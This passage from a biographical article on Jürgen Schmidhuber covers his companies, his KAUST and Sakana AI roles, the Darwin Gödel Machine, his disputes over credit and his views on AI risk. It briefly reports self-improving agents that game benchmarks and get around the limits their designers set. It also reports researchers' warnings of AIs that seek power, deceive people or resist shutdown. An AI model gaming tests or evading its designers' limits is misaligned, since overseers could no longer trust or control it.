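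Descriptions of NNAISENSE shifted from general-purpose AI towards industrial automation. In January 2017, Alma Mundi introduced it as an AGI start-up. In the Schott announcement, Schmidhuber still called general-purpose AI the "ultimate goal" of applying machine learning to factories. When the second round closed, Gomez talked about the strong business case for industrial automation. Startup.ch now lists NNAISENSE as a company formed in 2014 to build neural networks for industrial inspection, modelling and control, and mentions general-purpose AI only as one of IDSIA's research subjects. Schmidhuber moved from president to chief scientist in 2017, according to an older KAUST profile.

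### The sale to ACATIS

On 2 October 2025, ACATIS, a Frankfurt asset manager with about €10 billion under management, announced that it had bought all of NNAISENSE (ACATIS, 2025). It did not publish the price. The two companies had worked together for more than ten years, and ACATIS was using NNAISENSE's programs for financial prediction by January 2017.

ACATIS wanted the Large Investing Model, a generative model for financial markets that builds on technology by NNAISENSE and Alex Graves, Schmidhuber's former student who developed CTC. The model produces whole scenarios whose parts should fit together, rather than a single forecast for one share. If interest rates rise in a scenario, bonds and bank shares should move consistently with that rise. The model draws on company figures, economic data and less conventional sources. NNAISENSE planned to use it in a share fund designed to make money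 whether the market rises or falls.

The sale took NNAISENSE a long way from its original plan. In 2018 the company was developing a stock-trading program called Quantenstein with a finance company, presumably ACATIS, and hoped that it would pay for future research. After the sale, the purpose of the research was to improve the investing. NNAISENSE kept its headquarters and research site in Lugano, with Gomez as chief executive, but it would now develop its main model for one owner in one industry. It had found a use for its research that someone would pay for, but it had not built a general-purpose AI, and the sale left little room for learning from one industry after another.

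It is unclear whether Schmidhuber kept a role. ACATIS named him as the leader of the founding group but mentioned no position for him. The European Commission called him a co-founder and former president in a profile saved in January 2026, but he had been a former president since 2017, so this doesn't show whether he still held another role. His KAUST group's page still listed him as chief scientist in May 2026, but the text is probably out of date, because it lists over 350 papers, the figure KAUST gave in 2021, while newer profiles list over 400. The Commission's profile also lists him as founder of juergen.AI and a board member of Delvitech.

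### Moving to Saudi Arabia

By the time of the sale, Schmidhuber had been working mainly in Saudi Arabia for four years. KAUST, which opened in 2009 on the Red Sea coast north of Jeddah with a $10 billion endowment, made him director of its AI Initiative from 1 October 2021. According to KAUST's *Professor Jürgen Schmidhuber appointed as the Director*, his job was to plan the initiative's research, recruit professors, develop courses and start-up activities, and work with companies and public bodies in Saudi Arabia and abroad. Wolfgang Heidrich had been the initiative's interim director, and Bernard Ghanem stayed on as deputy director.

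KAUST also wanted more AI research because it expected AI to help analyse data from Saudi Arabia's "gigaprojects", the government's huge construction schemes, and to help with hydrogen, carbon capture, solar and wind power. The university promised the initiative excellent hardware, and in 2024 it was close to finishing a new supercomputer, Shaheen III. It gave no budget for the initiative in either announcement of the appointment.

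Schmidhuber explained his move to KAUST in a May 2024 interview with Al-Monitor, *AI pioneer Schmidhuber bets on Saudi Arabia for trillion-dollar breakthrough*. He said KAUST had "offered excellent conditions and made it easy to switch" and pointed to a 2016 ranking that put the university first in the world for research impact per professor. He also considered the post compatible with his old aim of building an AI smarter than himself. A new director would be expected to give such reasons in public, and he did not discuss pay or what he disliked about Lugano.

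His main example of the research was an "artificial chemist". A neural network is trained on records of many reactions, which list the starting substances, temperature, pressure, catalyst and product, and it learns to predict the product's properties. A chemist could then use it to search through untried reactions. A laboratory that tests 20 mixtures a week would need almost ten years to test 10,000, but a reasonably accurate network could rank them all first, so that the laboratory starts with the most promising 20. Schmidhuber hoped to find materials that remove carbon dioxide from the air and better membranes for desalination. Predictions are least reliable for substances unlike those in the training records, and the most interesting new materials are likely to be among those substances. In the interview, he gave no accuracy figures and named no material that the method had produced.

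He also reported good progress on meta-learning, again without details, and said that his group was still working on LSTM. Keeping his doctoral students was difficult because laboratories abroad regularly made them excellent offers, though he thought the Gulf countries were getting better at bringing some of them back.

### China and American chips

Large neural networks need specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. That gives the US government influence over research in other countries. KAUST has close ties with China. In 2023, 34% of its postdoctoral researchers were Chinese, according to Al-Monitor, which also cited an October 2023 Financial Times report that some people at KAUST feared the university could lose access to Nvidia and AMD chips because of joint AI work with China.

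When Al-Monitor asked whether this worried him, Schmidhuber said that he could not predict what superpowers would do and that everyone hoped there would be no shortage. He did not say whether his group had changed any of its collaborations. The fear was reasonable, since losing chips would have hurt his kind of research more than most. However, neither the interview nor Al-Monitor's summary of the earlier report describes such a loss.

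### His titles at KAUST and in Moscow

On 1 July 2024 KAUST announced a Center of Excellence for Generative AI (Arab News, *How Saudi Arabia’s KAUST is pushing the envelope on Generative AI possibilities*). Generative AI produces text, images or other material, as ChatGPT does. KAUST (2024) named Ghanem as chair and Schmidhuber as co-chair. Ghanem had been deputy director under Schmidhuber but held the higher title at the new centre. The centre is meant to train specialists and develop systems suited to Saudi needs, in line with Vision 2030, the government's plan for the economy.

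In November 2026, KAUST's profile of Schmidhuber described him as co-chair of the centre and professor of computer science. It no longer introduced him as director of the AI Initiative, though it still listed the initiative further down, with the year 2021 and no end date. The centre seems to have replaced the initiative in his work. An older profile opened with his hope that "the new AI initiative" would contribute to a new golden age for science, and the current profile has the same sentence with the centre's name instead.

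KAUST also lists him as chief scientific advisor, from 2021, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow, a non-profit with 266 employees and 36 research groups. The older KAUST profile, written before the generative AI centre existed, dates the post from 2021 to the "present". The current profile gives no end date, but it also gives none for his presidency of NNAISENSE, which he gave up in 2017. The European Commission's profile does not mention AIRI. He probably took the post, since he or his university has listed it for years, but these profiles do not show whether he still advises the institute or what he did for it.

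### Sakana AI

On 24 September 2026 Schmidhuber became Chief Scientific Advisor of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023 by David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito. Jones is one of the inventors of the Transformer. Ha, the chief executive, had published "World Models" with Schmidhuber in 2018. The paper returned to Schmidhuber's 1990 division between a controller that acts and a world model that predicts the results. It showed that a controller can learn inside the world model's predictions, without acting in the real environment. According to Sakana AI (2026), Ha described the collaboration at a company symposium in Tokyo in October, where Schmidhuber gave the keynote.

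Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) that Schmidhuber would keep his current positions, travel to Tokyo regularly and help guide its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, so the job is almost certainly part-time. Sakana AI's *Company Info* still listed him in the role in early December. He said that the future of intelligence was "not just language" and that he wanted to connect Japan's work on neural networks with its work on robots. The company is developing world models for factories and logistics, so that a robot's controller can test an action in simulation before the robot performs it.

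Sakana AI had set up the lab in June to use AI to redesign how people develop AI. Riethmüller describes the scope in *AIs that program themselves* as everything from a model's architecture to its training and evaluation. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* divides the programme into four phases. The company first builds models designed to act as agents, then uses them to do research from start to finish. In the third phase, agents write and test the code of the models they run on. The last phase is to make the technology available to countries and institutions without enormous computing centres.

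That last phase depends on self-improvement needing little computing power. Sakana AI argues that Japan can't match the computing power of the largest American and Chinese companies and should look for methods that learn from fewer trials. Its ShinkaEvolve system solved some optimisation problems with only 150 attempts. This is encouraging for problems where a program can check each attempt quickly, but testing a new way to train a large language model can take weeks and a lot of money per attempt, so even 150 might be too many.

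### Testing instead of proof

The lab's best-known precursor is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI developed with the University of British Columbia and published in May 2025, more than a year before Schmidhuber joined. His 2003 Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the change will help, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper by other researchers, describes this as relaxing the requirement from proof to "empirical validation", and says the first workable systems of this kind appeared when capable language models arrived.

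The machine is a population of coding agents. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to solve programming problems, so it can edit its own code. In each round, the system picks some agents from an archive, has them modify themselves and tests the results on programming tasks. It adds the new versions that still work to the archive and discards the rest.

Suppose the first agent solves 40 of 200 tasks. It rewrites its file-editing tool, and the new version solves 60. The higher score is enough to justify the change, without a proof that the new tool is an improvement. Another version solves only 37 tasks but has a new way of searching through code. It stays in the archive, whereas a system that kept only the current best version would have discarded it. One of its descendants may then combine that search method with a better editor and solve 75.

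In practice, the agents more than doubled their score over a run on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, gaining 30 percentage points. But a test score is much weaker evidence than a proof. An agent that solves an average of 40 tasks on a test of 200 will vary by about 6 either way by chance, so a rise from 40 to 44 is little evidence of improvement. The agents may also get better at the test without getting better at programming in general.

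*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) acknowledges that the system's procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive is fixed, so the system can't improve it. The top level of the system in Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis had the same limitation, which the Gödel machine avoided only in theory. Later systems have tried to avoid it in practice. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine changes the search to judge an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. This is close to the method in the thesis, which judged an evolver by the programs it produced.

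Sakana AI says Schmidhuber's ideas directly shaped the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name and goal clearly come from him. Its method draws at least as much on research on open-ended evolution, in which a search collects many different solutions instead of looking for a single best one, and on language models that can write useful code, as on his ideas.

The company also reports that such systems have made changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and that agents have found ways around the limits their designers set. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement, and promises to publish negative results and build in safeguards that others can verify. It did not specify those safeguards when it founded the lab.

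## Honours and disagreements over credit and AI risk

Professional societies have honoured Schmidhuber for his work on neural networks. He is far from "universally recognized" as the father of modern AI, though Sakana AI introduced him that way. The most prestigious prize for deep learning went to three other researchers, with whom he had already been arguing over credit for years.

### Honours

The International Neural Network Society gave Schmidhuber its Helmholtz Award, a prize for research on perception, in 2013. The Computational Intelligence Society of the IEEE, an international engineering association, gave him its Neural Networks Pioneer Award in 2016 for "pioneering contributions to deep learning and neural networks". He is a member of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts. KAUST also lists a 2016 award for AI pioneers from the chip maker Nvidia, a place among the business magazine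 *Bilanz*'s 100 leaders of Switzerland in 2018, the Steiger Award in 2019, and a 2016 Swiss award given to IDSIA as a whole.

The 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, went to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks. That phrase covers both having an idea and making it work, and most of Schmidhuber's disputes are about how to divide credit between the two.

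### The argument for more credit

In a 2015 article, Schmidhuber accused Hinton, Bengio and LeCun of citing one another heavily while failing to credit earlier pioneers. The rule behind the complaint, as Andreas Maier reports it in *Five Months in Munich* (2026), is that whoever invents a method should get credit for inventing it, and whoever popularizes it only for popularizing it. A researcher who unknowingly reinvents a method would still have to cite the first inventor after learning of the earlier work.

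His evidence is mostly a matter of dates. In June 2026 he published "Munich 1991: the Roots of the Current AI Boom", an essay that traces much of today's AI to five months of that year:

| Date in 1991 | Munich work | Later work he connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Fast weight programmer | Transformer (2017) |
| 30 April | History compressor, and one network learning what another knows | Pre-training and distillation of language models |
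| 15 June | Hochreiter's thesis on the vanishing training signal | LSTM (1997), Highway Network and ResNet (2015) |
| 31 August | Paper on two competing networks | Generative adversarial networks (2014) |

David Ha wrote the preface and agreed that almost every core building block of modern systems dates from those months. Ha knows the technology well, but he is also Schmidhuber's co-author, and his company appointed Schmidhuber three months later.

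ResNet is probably the strongest example. The Highway Network came out seven months earlier and includes ResNet's formula as a special case. KAUST's profile goes further and counts another team's citations towards his lab's success, crediting the lab with a network "a variant of which has become the most cited AI" of the century.

Schmidhuber also applies the rule to other people's work, sometimes reducing his own claim to credit. In his Tokyo keynote of 26 October 2026, which Sakana AI published as an edited transcript, he credited Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa with starting deep learning in Ukraine in 1965, Shun-ichi Amari with training a five-layer network as a whole in 1967, and Seppo Linnainmaa with backpropagation in 1970.

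He also said that Carl Friedrich Gauss had a neural network in 1795. Gauss's method of least squares finds the multipliers for a set of inputs that minimise the squared error. A network with one weight w and the output wx solves the same problem, so the mathematics is right. But a shared equation is a weak basis for credit, because nearly every new method shares one with older work. Gauss was fitting formulas to measurements and did not propose connecting many such units in layers, which give modern networks most of their power.

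Schmidhuber makes a similar claim about generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. He regards them as a version of his 1990 work on artificial curiosity. He also objected to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for Hinton and John Hopfield, arguing that Amari had published the Hopfield network, a kind of recurrent network, before Hopfield did.

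### LeCun's replies

LeCun has been his bluntest opponent. In 2016 he told The New York Times that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and kept claiming credit he didn't deserve. Schmidhuber later replied that LeCun had not provided a single example, and LeCun's statement to the Times did not include one.

LeCun has since been more specific, especially about world models. In 2022 he published a plan for intelligent machines built around them, and within weeks Schmidhuber complained that it repeated work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it. LeCun did not want a "sterile dispute", but he answered that neither of them had invented the idea. He traced it to control engineering, with neural network versions in the late 1980s by Michael Jordan, Paul Werbos and others. When he faced a complaint in April 2026 that he had left Schmidhuber out of a lecture at Brown University, he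 gave much the same answer. He added that "ideas are a dime a dozen" and that what matters is showing how to make them work.

Schmidhuber accepts that this earlier work exists, according to DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument*, a software developer's history of the dispute. He claims only that his February 1990 report was the first to use the term "world model" for a neural network that makes such predictions. LeCun's examples are a good answer to anyone who says that Schmidhuber invented world models, but they don't refute this narrower claim or excuse leaving out his work. Other researchers remember that work. The ICLR machine learning conference had him give the first invited talk at its workshop on world models that same April (ICLR, *Invited Talk # 1*, 2026).

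The 2022 plan also introduced JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. Suppose two cameras photograph the same scene. One network sums up the left picture in a few numbers, another sums up the right picture, and a predictor estimates the right picture's numbers from the left picture's. Training reduces the prediction error. The system never has to predict individual pixels, most of which don't matter. But if both networks always output 0, the error is 0 even though they have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and any such system needs some way to prevent it.

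In March 2026 Schmidhuber argued that JEPA was "essentially identical" to Predictability Maximization (PMAX), which he and his student Daniel Prelinger developed in 1992. PMAX also has two networks that summarize related inputs, and one learns to predict the other's summary. In its simplest version, the network whose summary is predicted must also be able to reconstruct its input from that summary, so it can't output 0 for every input.

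LeCun answered with a joke, which appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*. He said he had written f(x) = 0 in high school and, since every theory is a special case of that equation, "I invented everything". The joke is a good reply to very general claims, such as the one about Gauss, but a poor reply to the claim about PMAX, which specifies the networks, what they should learn and several ways to prevent collapse. Prelinger also tested PMAX, and it beat an earlier method on a stereo vision task.

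"Essentially identical" is still too strong. The 1992 networks were very small, and the later systems prevent collapse in other ways. I-JEPA, a 2023 version from LeCun's colleagues at Meta, updates one network as a slow-moving average of the other, and it was trained on a large collection of photographs in under three days on 16 graphics processors. Making this work at that scale was an achievement. But DeSegur found no citation of PMAX in any of four JEPA papers published between 2023 and 2026, and LeCun's argument about making ideas work doesn't justify the omission. The papers should have cited the 1992 paper so that readers could see who published what.

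### Fast weights and the Transformer

Schmidhuber's most consequential claim is that his fast weight programmer was the first kind of Transformer. In the earlier example of its table of weights, W, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) held the values (2, 3) and (5, 1), so W had the rows (2, 5) and (3, 1). A query that partly matches both keys, (1, 0.5), returns

(2×1 + 5×0.5, 3×1 + 1×0.5) = (4.5, 3.5).

A *linear* Transformer, a type that researchers developed around 2020, can do the same calculation without the table. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. Here the scores are 1 and 0.5. It then multiplies each value by its score and adds:

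1 × (2, 3) + 0.5 × (5, 1) = (4.5, 3.5).

The answers agree for any numbers, because only the order of the calculation differs:

(v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ) q = v₁(k₁ᵀq) + v₂(k₂ᵀq).

Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber set out this equivalence in their 2021 paper "Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers". Schmidhuber had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone can check the algebra. Maier also accepts the equivalence and dates the outer-product version to the March 1991 report.

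The 2017 Transformer isn't linear. It puts the scores through a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. (It also rescales the scores first, but that doesn't affect the point here.) Scores of 1 and 0.5 become 0.62 and 0.38, and the output is about (3.13, 2.24).

The difference matters more when the scores are large. With the query (10, 5), the linear rule returns (45, 35), ten times the earlier mixture. Softmax gives the first value more than 99% of the weight and returns about (2.02, 2.99), close to the stored (2, 3). The 2017 design can therefore pick out one memory even when the query partly matches another, which the linear rule can't do with the same query. But softmax needs each score separately, so the model can't merge all the earlier text into one fixed-size table. As Schmidhuber pointed out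 in Tokyo, 1,000 times more text then takes a million times more computation, whereas the linear version needs only 1,000 times more.

According to Maier, the 2017 team also added or combined sets of keys and queries that work side by side, information about each word's position, a training recipe, and calculations arranged to suit modern chips. Together these made attention, the general name for this kind of lookup, work well on large amounts of real text. Maier concludes that it is wrong to say Schmidhuber simply invented the Transformer in 1991, and also wrong to call his work from that year a vague precursor.

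That seems right about the mathematics. But Maier also writes of a "mathematical genealogy", which would normally mean that one work descended from the other, and he gives no evidence that the 2017 team drew on the fast weight papers. Their paper cites LSTM but not fast weights, and its attention mechanism came from research on machine translation. Schmidhuber published an important part of the Transformer first, but probably didn't directly influence the people who built it. Sakana AI, which Llion Jones of the 2017 team co-founded, calls Schmidhuber's version "the first Transformer", but this adds little support because Schmidhuber advises the company and it has an interest in praising him.

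### His view of AI risk

In May 2023, as several prominent researchers were warning about AI, Schmidhuber told The Guardian that the rise of AI was inevitable and that people should not fear it. Some of his reasons apply to AI that people use as a tool, and others to AI that chooses its own goals.

About tools, he argues that most researchers are trying to help. Teslarati quotes him as saying that "about 95 percent of all AI research" aims to make people live longer, healthier and happier, though he admitted that some of the rest goes into weapons. According to VoiceRank's summary of another interview, a weak source, he also said that companies have to build friendly AI because customers want it. The 95% is presumably a rough guess, and even if it is accurate, well-meant research can still produce something dangerous.

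In a November 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber said that AIs that choose their own goals had existed in his lab for decades, and that AIs without this freedom would never become as smart. He expects them to go to outer space, where most of the matter and energy is. There they would build robots, self-replicating factories and more AIs, and spread through the solar system, the galaxy and eventually the visible universe. This would take tens of billions of years because nothing travels faster than light, and people would not be able to follow. He compared the change to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago.

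He had held this view for years. In 2017, in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said he was not worried, that people would "no longer occupy the summit of creation", and that they should be delighted to take part in the process. So his optimism is at least as much about the universe as about people, and it never included a promise that they would stay in charge.

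The Tokyo keynote was more practical. Schmidhuber described robots that could learn to operate every existing tool and machine, so that "machines can make more of themselves", and hoped that Japan and Germany would lead in building them. He called the future "bright", predicting that AI would keep getting ten times cheaper every five years and that everybody would have many AIs making their lives longer, happier and healthier.

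The published transcript of the keynote does not mention space or danger. The self-replicating machines are much like those in his 2024 talk, but Schmidhuber now presents them as a way for two industrial countries to recover their former position. That suited an audience from Japanese companies and research institutions, and it does not show that he has changed his mind. A month earlier, he had written in his history of recursive self-improvement that the full version of it would also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

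Schmidhuber claims that the rise of AI is unstoppable, and if so, there is little point in trying to pause it. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic, a leading American AI company, has warned that self-improving AI could develop too fast for institutions to keep up, and has suggested that a global pause might then be worth considering. Schmidhuber's claim is plausible for AI research in general, since many countries and companies want the benefits. It is less convincing for the most advanced systems, which depend on specialised chips from a few suppliers. Governments might be able to slow the development of those systems even if they could never stop AI research.

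### AIs with their own goals

Hinton's prediction about the most capable AIs is similar to Schmidhuber's, but the two disagree about whether such AIs would leave people unharmed. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, reported Hinton's fear that AI would start to set itself objectives such as gaining power. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported his warning that we do not know how to keep superintelligence under control. Schmidhuber doesn't offer a method of control either. He expects the most capable AIs to choose their own goals and collect enormous resources, which is close to what Hinton fears.

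Schmidhuber thinks superintelligent AIs would mostly leave humans alone. He told Teslarati that people should worry about beings that are similar to themselves and share their goals, because those beings may end up competing with them, even to the point of war. Two countries might fight over a river, for example, because both need the water. He expects a superintelligent AI to have different interests and little use for the Earth. The planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI looking for energy would do far better elsewhere.

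But AIs could harm people without sharing their goals. People have wiped out many species by clearing land those species needed, even though their goals were different. An AI would also have to start on Earth, where it would need metal, electricity and launch sites before it could use anything in space. Schmidhuber's remarks suggest that this stage could be long. In Tokyo he said that computers get about a million times cheaper over a few decades, while robots had become only three to five times better in 30 years. During this stage, AIs would share the planet with people, who might try to switch them off.

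He also expects many AIs with different goals, competing and cooperating, instead of one superintelligence. This makes it less likely that a single system takes over everything, but it doesn't obviously protect people, because competing AIs have a reason to grab the nearest resources first. Commercial pressure would not help much at that point either, since an AI that can get its own energy and materials no longer needs customers. None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely, but Schmidhuber's argument that AIs will eventually have reason to leave Earth gives them very little reason to be careful until then.

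Bengio, who had warned that superintelligent systems might deceive people and try to preserve themselves, has also become more optimistic. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. Schmidhuber's optimism instead depends mainly on what he expects AIs to want.

The disputes over credit and AI risk divide the field differently. LeCun, who opposes Schmidhuber most sharply over credit, shares his doubt that AI threatens human survival.
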